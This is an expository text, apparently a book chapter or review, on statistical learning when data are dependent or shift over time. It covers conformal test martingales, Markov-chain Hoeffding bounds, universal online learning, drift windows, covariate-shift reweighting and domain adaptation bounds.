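A second example, with 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company, gave a much closer result. The capital ended at 100.50 and showed no departure from exchangeability until about the 650th absence. Other settings gave stronger results, including a final capital of 3,446.75, but Ville's inequality applies to a betting scheme chosen before the data arrive. A tester who tried several settings and reported the best result would need a higher threshold.

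In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested how quickly the method detects a known change. They trained predictors of wine quality on 1,000 white wines, ran the test on another 1,000 white wines, and then switched to red. They split the capital between bets on small values of pₙ, bets on large values and no bet, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With the alarm set to go off when the capital reached 100, the median delay after the switch was 55 red wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees.

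The delay depended heavily on the choice of score. The delays above are for signed errors. With the absolute errors of a third predictor, a support vector machine, the median delay was 720 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs went through all 1,000 red wines without an alarm. In a related experiment, the capital grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy had suffered most from the switch.

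### Why the alarm comes late

A test of this kind can detect a change only after it has begun because, as with Bernoulli's urn, the earlier cases contain no information about a coming change. Any alarm before the change is therefore false. After the change, the capital still takes time to grow. With the betting function f(p) = 1.5 − p, one case can multiply it by at most 1.5, so getting from 1 to 100 takes at least 12 cases, even if every new error is far larger than all earlier ones.

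The wait is longer if the tester has already lost money. Under exchangeability this function keeps the expected capital at 1, but the typical capital shrinks by about 4 percent per case, because rare large gains keep the average up. After 1,000 exchangeable cases it is typically on the order of 10⁻²⁰. If all new errors then come from the upper half of the old range, the tester needs about 260 more cases to reach a capital of 100, compared with about 22 for a tester who starts with a capital of 1 when the change happens.

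One remedy is the CUSUM procedure, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any earlier time, however low it was then. Its guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually occur, but Vovk proves that under the i.i.d. assumption the expected number of cases before the first false alarm is at least c. In the wine experiment, CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 was about as fast as the simple alarm with a threshold of 100, but the change in that experiment came early, after 1,000 wines.

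A test that accumulates evidence slowly may also fail to detect a change. New cases join the collection used to rank later ones, so after a while the new distribution looks typical and the capital stops growing. Vovk and colleagues saw this in some of their runs with red wines. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination and discusses methods that compare every new case with a fixed reference set instead.

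With a fixed reference set, the ranks are no longer independent, but *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) gives an exact formula for the distribution of the next rank given the earlier ones. The ranks behave like draws from a Pólya urn. For example, 19 reference scores divide the line into 20 gaps, and the first new score falls into each gap with probability 1/20. If it falls into the top gap, the next score lands there too with probability 2/21. A tester can bet against these probabilities and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

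Such monitoring works better on some systems than on others. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applied a conformal test martingale to language models that screen text for harmful content. With one common setting, the test detected every shift for encoder models, which process a whole text at once. It detected 57 to 77 percent of shifts for decoder models, which process text from left to right, because their scores varied more even without a shift.

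An alarm is also ambiguous, because dependence can break exchangeability just as a change in distribution can. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting models that adapt during use. Successive forecast errors can be dependent, and adaptation can strengthen the dependence in the scores that the monitor ranks. An alarm may then result from the model's own updates, even if the process it forecasts has not changed.

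Someone following Bernoulli's advice to make new observations can use a sequential test to decide when to start, with a known limit on false alarms. The test cannot correct the predictions made between the change and the alarm, and a low capital does not show that conditions are stable.

The hospital faces one more delay because it learns how long patients stay only when they leave. A score based on the features alone would avoid this delay. In the wine experiment, a score based only on how far each wine's chemical features were from those of the training wines, without using quality, had the shortest median delay, 29 wines. But such a score cannot detect a change that does not affect the features. If a new disease has the same symptoms as an old one but takes twice as long to cure, the patients look the same on admission, and the first evidence of the change comes when they stay past their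 predicted discharge.

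## Learning from dependent observations

Neighbouring observations may resemble each other even when their source never changes. For example, patients who arrive at a hospital in the same week may have caught the same infection. The mildest way to relax the i.i.d. assumption is therefore to drop independence but still assume a stable source. Most guarantees for i.i.d. data then still hold with wider error margins, provided that the dependence between observations fades quickly enough as the time between them grows.

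### What 25,550 dependent reports are worth

Suppose someone reports colours from Bernoulli's urn of 3,000 white and 2,000 black pebbles. At each turn they repeat their previous report with probability 0.9 and report a fresh draw, made with replacement, with probability 0.1. Each report is still white with probability 3/5, but a white report is followed by another white one with probability 0.96, and a black report by another black one with probability 0.94. The reports form a two-state Markov chain.

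Two reports k steps apart show the same draw if no fresh draw came between them, which has probability 0.9ᵏ. Otherwise they are independent. Their correlation is therefore 0.9ᵏ, and for a long series the variance of the observed share of white is about

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + 2(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)] = 19p(1 − p)/n, with p = 3/5.

For independent draws the variance would be p(1 − p)/n, so n reports estimate p about as precisely as n/19 independent draws, a number statisticians call the effective sample size. If Bernoulli's 25,550 draws were dependent in this way, their effective sample size would be about 1,345. The odds that the observed share lies within his limits of 0.58 and 0.62 would fall from more than 1,000:1 to less than 7:1.

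The same factor appears in a version of Hoeffding's inequality that Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, proved for stationary Markov chains with any number of states:

P( |observed average − true average| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε² × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) ).

Here λ measures how strongly the chain depends on its previous state, and for the urn reports it equals the chance of repetition. Mathematicians proved similar bounds for chains with finitely many states in the 1990s, and *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (2026) gives a shorter proof of the general bound. The table applies the inequality to 25,550 reports.

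| Chance of repeating the last report | Worth in independent draws | Margin at 99 percent confidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,550 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 8,517 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1,345 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 128 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 13 | 46 |

More reports can make up for any of these losses. With a 0.9 chance of repetition, about 180,500 reports provide the same guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 9,503 independent draws.

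The calculation takes the chance of repetition as known. An observer can estimate it from the reports, but can detect only dependence that lasts a short time compared with the whole record. Suppose someone also replaces the urn with a different one about once in every 100,000 draws. A series of 25,550 reports will probably include no replacement, so the observer will keep dividing by 19, even though estimating the long-run share would take millions of reports.

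### Mixing and blocking

Few real series are Markov chains with a known λ. Theorems for other series usually assume mixing, which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent. One common measure, β(a), compares the part of a series before a gap of a observations with the part after it. It is the total variation distance between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if the two parts were independent. A series is β-mixing if β(a) approaches 0 as the gap grows. For the urn reports with a 0.9 chance of repetition,

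β(a) = 0.48 × 0.9ᵃ⁺¹.

For endless reports of a single pebble's colour, which are exchangeable but not mixing, β(a) stays at 0.48 however long the gap.

Mixing lets mathematicians reuse proofs for independent data through a technique called blocking. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, set it out for stationary series. With blocks of equal length, the argument runs as follows:

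1. Cut the series into 2m blocks of a observations each.
2. Set every second block aside. The m blocks that remain are a observations apart.
3. Replace the remaining blocks, one at a time, with independent blocks that have the same distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most (m − 1)β(a) in total.
4. Apply an inequality for independent data to the m block averages.
5. Do the same for the blocks set aside in step 2. The average of the whole series can be off by ε only if the average of one of the two halves is off by at least ε, so the bound on the probability doubles.

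The block length is a compromise, since longer blocks are closer to independent but there are fewer of them. Blocks of 100 divide the 25,550 urn reports into 127 pairs, with 150 reports left over. The replacement in step 3 changes no probability by more than 0.15 percentage points. With Hoeffding's inequality in step 4, the share of white is within about 16 percentage points of the truth at 99 percent confidence. Stocker and colleagues use an inequality that accounts for the variance of the block averages, which reduces the margin to about 8 points. The Markov chain inequality gave a margin of 4.4 points.

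Blocking is less precise because it uses less information about the series, but it works for any stationary series with a known bound on β(a). It also extends to whole classes of predictors, with the number of blocks replacing the number of observations.

### What dependence costs a prediction set

Split conformal prediction often achieves close to its target coverage on time series, although the proof of its guarantee requires exchangeability. The coverage-gap theorem of Barber and colleagues does not explain this. It bounds the loss of coverage using how much the distribution of the data changes when the new case is swapped with an old one. In a series whose neighbouring values are alike, swapping usually changes the distribution substantially, so the theorem allows for a large loss of coverage.

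Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, found a better explanation. They delete a block of a cases from the series and compare two arrangements of what is left. The remaining pieces are nearly independent if a is large, and deleting a of the n held-out scores moves the cutoff by at most a ranks. For a stationary series and a predictor fitted on separate data, they prove that

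P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α − min [ (a + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(a) ],

where the minimum is over the possible gaps a, and L is the number of preceding observations that the predictor uses for each prediction.

Suppose a predictor uses no preceding observations, and each of its errors repeats the last one with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a fresh draw from a continuous distribution. Then β(a) is 0.9ᵃ⁺¹. With 1,000 held-out cases, the best choice of a is about 50, and coverage falls by at most 5.9 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, it falls by at most 0.8 points. An earlier bound, from *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022), has √(a/n) where Barber and Pananjady's has a/n. Without its constants and logarithmic factors, the earlier bound would allow losses of about 23 points with 1,000 cases and 8 points with 10,000. Barber and Pananjady also construct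 stationary series for which a 90 percent prediction set loses more than a fifth of the coverage their bound allows it to lose, so nobody can improve the bound much without further assumptions.

If the predictor is trained on an earlier part of the same series, the first held-out cases may resemble the training data too closely. Barber and Pananjady's theorem for this situation allows for a second gap, between the training cases and the held-out ones.

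The guarantee is still an average, which matters more when the observations are dependent. In the example with repeated errors, about 10 percent of the intervals miss in the long run, but after one miss the chance of another is about 91 percent. A hospital using such a predictor would see long stretches without a miss and then many misses in a row.

Stocker and colleagues used simulations to compare the effect of dependence between observations with the effect of a change in their distribution. They fitted a simple forecaster to 300 observations, calibrated it on the next 300 and tested it on another 300. For three kinds of stationary series, including one in which each value was 0.8 times the previous value plus noise, ordinary split conformal prediction with a 90 percent target covered close to 90 percent of outcomes. In a fourth series, the observations were independent but their mean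 rose by one standard deviation at the start of the test period, and coverage fell to about 84 percent.

### Convergence without a rate

The bounds above require a known rate of forgetting. A weaker assumption is that the series is stationary and ergodic, so its long-run frequencies equal its probabilities. Endless reports of one pebble's colour are stationary but not ergodic. The urn reports are ergodic whenever the chance of repetition is below 1.

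Ergodicity is enough for learning in the long run. According to *Uniform convergence of Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (2010), if a class of rules has finite VC dimension, the observed errors of its rules converge uniformly to their risks under every stationary ergodic process. But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no formula gives a sufficient sample size for all such processes.

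The urn reports show why. If the chance of repetition is 0.99999999, a million reports have at least a 99 percent chance of all being the same colour. Any proposed number of reports is too small if the chance of repetition is close enough to 1. Each of these chains is also mixing, so mixing alone gives no rate either, and the rate comes from a known upper bound on β(a).

Under ergodicity, certainty still has no ceiling, but nobody can calculate, as Bernoulli did, how many trials a given degree of certainty requires.

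The long-run average may also be the wrong thing to estimate. If someone replaces the urn with probability 1/100 before every draw, and each urn's share of white pebbles is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the series is ergodic and the observed share of white converges to 1/2. But the chance of drawing white next depends on the current urn, which may hold 90 percent white pebbles.

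### How little a learner can assume

Stationarity, mixing and ergodicity make proofs easier, but learning may be possible without them. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, looks for the weakest assumption that could work. Anyone who sets out to learn already assumes that learning is possible, so Hanneke asks whether there is an "optimistically universal" method, one that succeeds under every process for which some method succeeds.

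In this theory the features X₁, X₂, … may follow any process at all. The labels are Yₜ = f*(Xₜ), where the target function f* is unknown but fixed. A method succeeds under a process if its long-run average loss approaches 0 for every possible target function, with losses that cannot exceed some maximum. Hanneke considers three settings, which an email filter can illustrate:

- In inductive learning, the developers train the filter on n labelled messages and never change it again.
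- In self-adaptive learning, the filter keeps adjusting to new messages after training, but nobody tells it which of them are spam.
- In online learning, the filter learns the correct label of each message after guessing it.

For inductive and self-adaptive learning, a condition on long-run frequencies decides whether success is possible. For a set A of possible cases, let

μ̂(A) = lim sup (1/n) × (number of X₁, …, Xₙ that fall in A), as n → ∞.

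μ̂(A) is the limit of the share of cases that fall in A or, if the share has no limit, the highest level to which it keeps returning. The condition is that, for every sequence of sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … such that no case belongs to all of them, the expected value of μ̂(Aₖ) approaches 0 as k grows.

For any division of the possible messages into infinitely many kinds, the long-run share of messages whose kind did not appear among the first n must approach 0 as n grows.

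The simplest process that violates the condition is Xᵢ = i, which never produces the same case twice. Let Aₖ contain all whole numbers from k upwards. No number belongs to every Aₖ, yet each Aₖ contains all but finitely many of the cases, so μ̂(Aₖ) is 1 for every k. If a coin toss determines each number's label, a learner who has seen the labels of 1 to n can only guess the label of n + 1. This is Leibniz's example of the curves, with time on the horizontal axis and curves of any shape allowed.

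Every stationary process satisfies the condition, and so do some processes whose relative frequencies never converge. In one of Hanneke's examples, only two cases occur, in alternating stretches of 2, 6, 18, 54 and so on. The share of each case keeps moving between about 1/4 and 3/4. Learning is still easy, because a learner who has seen the label of each case can predict every later label.

### A method that works whenever any does

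Hanneke proves that for every process that satisfies the condition, some inductive method succeeds, though it may have to be designed for that particular process. If the features can take a continuous range of values, no single inductive method succeeds for all these processes, but a single self-adaptive method does. Even without labels, new messages provide valuable information about where future cases are likely to fall. Hanneke remarks that very few common methods use this information.

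Methods that work for i.i.d. data can fail badly on dependent data. Hanneke constructs a series of numbers between 0 and 1 on which the nearest-neighbour rule fails. This rule gives each new case the label of the most similar past case. In each period of the series, most numbers fall at random in one half of the interval, while a smaller group of evenly spaced numbers fills the other half. The halves swap roles from period to period, and the periods grow rapidly longer. The random and evenly spaced numbers have opposite labels.

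At the end of a period, the quieter half contains mostly evenly spaced numbers. If training stops then, nearly all the random numbers that later fall in that half have an evenly spaced number as their nearest neighbour, so the rule mislabels them. When training stops at the worst moments, the rule's average error approaches 100 percent. Another method would succeed, because the series still satisfies the condition.

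A learner cannot check the condition. Hanneke proves that if infinitely many cases are possible, no consistent test can tell whether a process permits learning in any of the three settings. A consistent test may make mistakes for any length of time, provided that it is almost certainly right in the end.

Suppose that such a test exists. Someone could construct a series that repeats one familiar case until the test is nearly certain to indicate that learning is possible. The series could then contain only new cases until the test is nearly certain to indicate the opposite, and keep alternating in this way. The test would never settle on a result, although one of the two is correct. Hanneke concludes that the possibility of learning "truly is an assumption, rather than a testable hypothesis".

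### When the labels keep arriving

Online learning is possible under more processes than inductive or self-adaptive learning. Suppose a hospital sees one patient with disease 1, then two with disease 2, three with disease 3 and so on, and no disease ever comes back. A doctor who stops learning will eventually see only unfamiliar diseases. A doctor who learns each patient's outcome needs to make at most one mistake per disease. The first 5,050 patients have 100 different diseases, so at most 2 percent of the predictions are wrong. After 500,500 patients, at most 0.2 percent are wrong.

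This depends on the diseases lasting longer and longer. If each one affected only ten patients, and the first patient's outcome were as unpredictable as a coin toss but the other nine could be predicted from it, the error rate would stay at about 5 percent.

Hanneke proved that online learning is possible only if, however the cases are divided into countably many kinds, the number of kinds that appear among the first T cases grows more slowly than T. Hanneke left open whether this condition is also sufficient and whether one method could succeed under every process that permits online learning, and offered prizes of $1,000 and $5,000 for the answers.

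Blanchard (2022) proved in *Universal Online Learning* that the answer to both questions is yes. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule fails in the online setting too, because a few misleading past cases can repeatedly be the nearest neighbours of new ones. Blanchard therefore deletes each past case once it has been the nearest neighbour of two new cases. With this change, the rule succeeds under every process for which any online method does.

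Like the ergodic theorems, these results concern only the long run. They do not limit how many mistakes a learner makes before its average loss becomes small.

### Restricting the possible laws

Hanneke and Blanchard allow any target function, so their conditions must exclude some processes. In *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, Hanneke and Wang (2025) ask what changes if the learner knows the target belongs to a given class of rules with two possible labels.

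If the class has finite VC dimension, online learning is possible under every process, including Xᵢ = i. The exact requirement, which is slightly weaker, is that the class has no infinite VCL tree. A VCL tree is a branching structure in which the learner meets one case, then two, then three and so on, and every combination of labels remains possible at every stage. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) gives a corresponding criterion for more than two labels.

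The method may still have to suit the process. The spam filters with a threshold for the share of links have VC dimension 1, so for each order in which messages could arrive, some method succeeds. But for any fixed method that does not use chance, there is a sequence on which it guesses wrong every time. Each new message has a share of links halfway between the highest share so far labelled genuine and the lowest labelled spam, and its label is the opposite of the method's guess. Every finite stretch of this sequence still fits some threshold.

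A method designed for that sequence would succeed. Hanneke and Wang prove that a single method succeeds under all processes exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Such a tree is a branching structure like the one in this example, with one case at each step.

For classes with an infinite VCL tree, only some processes permit learning. The learner must be able to list candidate predictors in advance so that one of the first M has an error rate close to 0 on the first n cases. M may grow with n, but ln M must grow more slowly than n. The logarithm plays the same role as in the bound for a finite class of predictors.

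### The target function stays fixed

Hanneke's theory allows the frequencies of the features to change in almost any way, but it requires the relation between features and label to stay fixed. Hanneke explicitly excludes noisy labels and drifting target functions. The theory therefore covers a disease with new symptoms, but not a disease with familiar symptoms and a new outcome, which Leibniz also had reason to fear.

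One could try to account for such changes by adding the date to each patient's features. The outcome would then be a fixed function of symptoms and date, even if the same symptoms led to recovery in one year and death in the next. But dates never repeat, so every case would be new, as in the process Xᵢ = i, and learning would be impossible in all three settings. A learner who leaves out the date assumes that it makes no difference.

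Restricting the possible laws helps if the restriction is true. Suppose patients with certain symptoms recover until some unknown date and die from that date on. A doctor who knows this can predict recovery until the first death and death from then on, and will make only one mistake. But the doctor cannot learn from past observations that the change will happen only once.

Blanchard and Jaillet (2022), in *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses*, drop the assumption of a fixed target function. The labels may be arbitrary, and an opponent may even choose them in response to the learner's earlier predictions. For bounded losses and most kinds of label, including any finite set of categories, learning is possible under the same processes as in Blanchard's theorem.

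However, success no longer requires the learner's average loss to approach 0, only to be no worse in the long run than that of the best fixed function. If a disease changes back and forth, so that the same symptoms lead to recovery in half of all cases and to death in the other half, every fixed function is wrong half the time. A learner that is also wrong half the time meets this standard.

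## Learning when the distribution changes

A theorem can guarantee accuracy, and not just performance that matches the best fixed rule, only if it assumes some limit on how the distribution changes. Researchers have mostly used three such limits. The first lets the distribution change, but only slowly. The second lets the frequencies of the features change, but not the relation of label to features. The third lets that relation change too, provided that some single rule works before and after the change. Each limit is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, but it is still an assumption about the world that has to stay true.

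### How many recent cases to use

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the current death rate for an operation. The outcomes are independent, each is 1 for a death or 0 for a survival, and the death rate changes by at most Δ from one patient to the next. The hospital averages the latest r outcomes, and this estimate has two sources of error.

The noise comes from having few cases. A single outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the average is at most 1/(2√r). The bias comes from using old cases. On average they are about r/2 steps old, so the rate they reflect differs from the current one by at most about rΔ/2. Together,

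expected error ≤ 1/(2√r) + rΔ/2.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the bound that goes with it:

r = (2Δ)^(−2/3), expected error ≤ (3/4) × (2Δ)^(1/3).

| Largest change per case | Best window | Bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.094 |
| 0.0001 | 292 | 0.044 |
| 0.00001 | 1,357 | 0.020 |
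| 0.000001 | 6,300 | 0.009 |

Bernoulli told people to make new observations when conditions change, and the formula gives the number of recent observations to use. If the rate can move by one percentage point per 1,000 cases, so that Δ is 0.00001, the hospital should use only about the last 1,360 cases. If it averaged 25,550 cases, as many as Bernoulli's draws, the noise would almost vanish but the bias could reach 0.13. In the earlier slow-drift example, where the share of white pebbles fell from 0.600 to 0.599 over 25,550 draws, the best window is about 55,000 draws, so Bernoulli could have used his whole record.

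The bound never falls below 0.02, however long the hospital keeps records, and a better method cannot remove this limit. Suppose the rate was 0.50 until 1,000 patients ago and has since either risen steadily to 0.51 or fallen steadily to 0.49. Earlier records are the same in both cases, and the best test for telling the cases apart from the last 1,000 outcomes is wrong about 36 percent of the time. An estimate less than 0.01 from the current rate would show which case holds, because no estimate can be that close to both 0.49 and 0.51. So no method can guarantee a probability above about 64 percent of coming that close, however many observations it uses. Lasting drift therefore creates the "asymptote" that Bernoulli denied, just as repeated exchanges of the urn do.

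### Learning a rule under drift

The same compromise applies to learning a predictor. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) reviews bounds for a class of rules with VC dimension ν when the distribution moves by at most Δ per step in total variation distance. If the predictor is trained on the r most recent cases, the noise is √(ν/r) and the bias is rΔ, up to constant factors. The best window is then (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) cases, and the predictor's risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by about (νΔ)^(1/3). For ν = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the window is about 4,600 cases and the excess risk is about 0.05, ignoring constant factors. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a lower bound of the same order, so more data cannot reduce the excess to zero.

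The limit is lower if some rule in the class is perfect at every moment. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) shows that a learner can then keep its error at ε as long as the drift is no faster than about ε²/ν. For the same ν and Δ, that allows an error of about 0.01. Halving the error requires drift four times slower, instead of eight times slower as in the general case.

These methods need to know Δ to choose their window, a requirement Mazzetto and Upfal call unrealistic. Their own method doesn't need Δ. It starts with a window containing only the most recent case. At each step it compares each rule's error rate on the latest r cases with its error rate on the latest 2r. If the largest difference is small enough to be noise, the window doubles. Otherwise, the distribution has changed and the method stops. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the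 best window.

The method can do better than the formula with Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal describe labels that flip back and forth in two small regions, so that the distribution moves by Δ at every step but stays close to where it started. A learner designed for the worst case uses a short window and has an excess of about Δ^(1/3). The adaptive method detects that old cases are still representative, so it uses far more of them and has an excess of about Δ.

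But the learner cannot tell how accurate its result is. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that the bias cannot be estimated when each distribution has produced only one observation. As with Bernoulli's changed urn, the hospital cannot use earlier outcomes to detect a jump in the death rate that came with the most recent patient. The guarantee remains true because it includes a term for the size of the jump, but the hospital does not know its value. The guarantee also concerns the distribution of the latest case. To extend it to next month's patients, the hospital must assume a limit on future drift, the premise Leibniz questioned.

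### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift the features may change suddenly and by a large amount, but P(y | x) must stay the same. Let p(x) be the frequency of features x in training and q(x) their frequency in deployment. If L(x) is a predictor's average loss on cases with features x, its risk in deployment is

R_Q(h) = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x).

The sum on the right is an average over training cases, with each case weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Statisticians call this importance weighting. L(x) is the same in both sums only because the relation between features and label has not changed.

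Suppose a diagnostic predictor errs on 2 percent of young patients and 20 percent of old ones. In the training data 90 percent of patients are young, so the overall risk of error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. In deployment half the patients are old, and the risk rises to 11 percent even though the error rate within each age group is unchanged. Developers can estimate the new risk from the training data by weighting each case by its age group's share in deployment divided by its share in training. Young patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and old ones 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 20 ≈ 11 percent. The developers could therefore have calculated this risk before deployment if they knew the new age mix.

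The price is precision, because the estimate now depends mostly on a few old patients. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size here is 36 percent of n, or about 360 for 1,000 training cases. Even that is too high for this example, because most of the errors are in the group with the large weight. The weighted risk estimate is about as precise as one from 200 patients drawn from the new population.

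The largest weight alone is a poor guide to how much precision is lost. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05 percent of the training data and 1 percent of the deployment population, and whose members each have a weight of 21. One existing method randomly discards cases until the rest resemble the new population, which leaves only about 5 percent of them. But the average squared weight is just 1.2, so by the rule of thumb the effective sample size is 83 percent of the actual size. Pournaderi proves that, up to a constant, this average determines the unavoidable loss of precision for prediction sets. The guarantee for weighted sets with 95 percent coverage corresponds to an effective sample size of about 19 percent, because the worst errors could all fall in the subgroup.

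Weighting matters less for fitting a predictor than for estimating its risk. A flexible predictor can learn the young and the old separately, so their proportions hardly affect what it learns. For kernel methods, which fit smooth functions by comparing cases, *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that the unweighted fit converges to the right function if the average squared weight is bounded. The unweighted fit can converge more slowly than the best possible rate, which the weighted fit reaches up to logarithmic factors.

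### When a group is missing

If the training data contain no old patients, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. The data are consistent with any error rate for old patients from 0 to 100 percent, so the risk in deployment could be anywhere from 1 to 51 percent. Adding more young patients to the training data does not narrow this range.

A very small group is almost as bad. If one training case in 1,000 is old and half the new patients are, each old case has a weight of 500, and a sample of 1,000 is only about as informative as four cases drawn from the new population. There is also a 37 percent chance that the sample contains no old patients, and the weighted average would not show that they were missing.

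Leibniz's new disease is a missing group of this kind. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the modern example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may overlook the abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Even if the relation between scans and illness has not changed, the training data cannot show what that relation is for kinds of scans that did not exist when the data were collected.

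### Weighted prediction sets

Tibshirani and colleagues used the same weights to restore the guarantee of conformal prediction. Suppose Shafer and Vovk's bag of tiles holds the n held-out cases and the new one. Under exchangeability, each tile is equally likely to be the new case. Under covariate shift, the joint density of the data is the density they would have without a shift, multiplied by the weight of whichever case is new. Tile i is therefore the new case with probability

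w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

In the example, an old patient's tile is nine times as likely to be the new one as a young patient's. The method weights each score by the probability that its tile is the new one, then finds the cutoff as the weighted method of Barber and colleagues does. Their method fixes its weights in advance and may lose coverage. Here the weights depend on the features, and the coverage is at least 1 − α if w is correct.

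The sets can become useless when there are few important cases. With 18 young and two old held-out patients, a new old patient has a share of 5/25, or 20 percent. The shares of the held-out scores then add up to only 80 percent, so a set with 90 percent coverage has to include every possible label. A new young patient has a share of less than 3 percent and gets an ordinary interval.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases so that some features became more common, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90 percent. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8 percent. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift, and the increase was about what one would expect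 from the smaller effective sample size.

In practice the hospital does not know the correct w, but it can estimate w from unlabelled cases by training a classifier to distinguish the features of old cases from those of new ones. If the classifier gives a case the probability c of being new, then c/(1 − c) is proportional to w. With weights estimated this way, average coverage in the experiment was 91.0 percent. The conditions were favourable, with only five features and a shift of exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumed. The other classifier sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which implied an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit its probabilities.

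Errors in the weights can substantially reduce coverage. Pournaderi cites a result that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error of the weights. If the hospital expects 40 percent of new patients to be old and the true figure is 50 percent, coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points. The hospital can reduce such errors by weighting only what has changed. In an example from Tibshirani and colleagues, two hospitals differ only in the share of patients with some sensitive characteristic, so the only number needed from the second hospital to compute the weights is its share.

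A similar correction works in the opposite case, which Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss as label shift. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The weights are then ratios of label frequencies.

All of this assumes that P(y | x) has not changed. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a two-sample test of this assumption. Such a test needs labels from deployment, and a hospital that has many of them needs the old data less.

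### A bound for a changed relation

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a predictor made from one distribution can work on another if the relation may change too. Let P be the training distribution and Q the one in deployment. For rules with two possible labels, their bound is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D + λ.

The first term is the risk in training. D measures how differently the two distributions look to the class of rules. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The last term is the smallest total error that a single rule can have on both distributions:

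λ = min [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)], over all rules h in the class.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves the minimum.

1. In deployment, h errs only where h* errs or where the two rules disagree. So R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the probability of disagreement under Q.
2. By the definition of D, that probability is at most D higher than the probability of disagreement under P.
3. Under P the two rules disagree only where one of them errs, so they disagree with probability at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

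Adding these up gives R_P(h) + D + R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

In principle, developers can estimate R_P(h) from training data and D from unlabelled cases, but λ depends on the labels in deployment, which they do not have. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that all known methods of computing distances such as D take exponential time even for simple classes.

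Suppose an email filter has a risk of 3 percent in training. Fraudsters then copy the wording of genuine delivery notices, and a fifth of all messages keep the same features but change their true label. D is 0 because the features have not changed. Every rule is wrong about those messages either before or after the change, so λ is at least 20 percent. The developers see a risk of 3 percent and no difference between the old and new messages, but they cannot observe λ, the only term that reflects the change. If every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, λ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

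### What no learner can do

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews theorems about learners with labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases. They show that covariate shift is not enough when only one of the bound's other two conditions, a small λ and a small D, holds. In the worst case, the learner's error then exceeds 1/2.

The missing group illustrates the first result. Suppose one rule is perfect for both young and old patients, so that λ is 0 and the relation never changes. If the training data contain only young patients, the learner still cannot distinguish that rule from others that give the same answers for young patients.

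The second result is more surprising, because D is small and the relation is fixed. Suppose the training cases are the even numbers from 2 to 1,000, all labelled 1, and the deployment cases are the odd numbers from 1 to 999, all labelled 0. One relation, "even numbers are 1 and odd numbers are 0", covers both. If the class contains only threshold rules, D is 0.002, because any threshold divides the two sets in almost the same proportions. A learner that fits the training data labels everything 1 and is wrong about every new case. Here λ is close to 1, because no threshold separates even numbers from odd ones.

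Some methods are designed to make D small. Domain-adversarial learning trains a network to learn features that predict the label but do not reveal whether a case came from training or deployment. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that this can remove information the predictor needs. If one hospital has older patients than another, removing age makes the two groups look alike. But if age also affects the outcome, every rule that uses the new features becomes less accurate, so λ grows as D shrinks.

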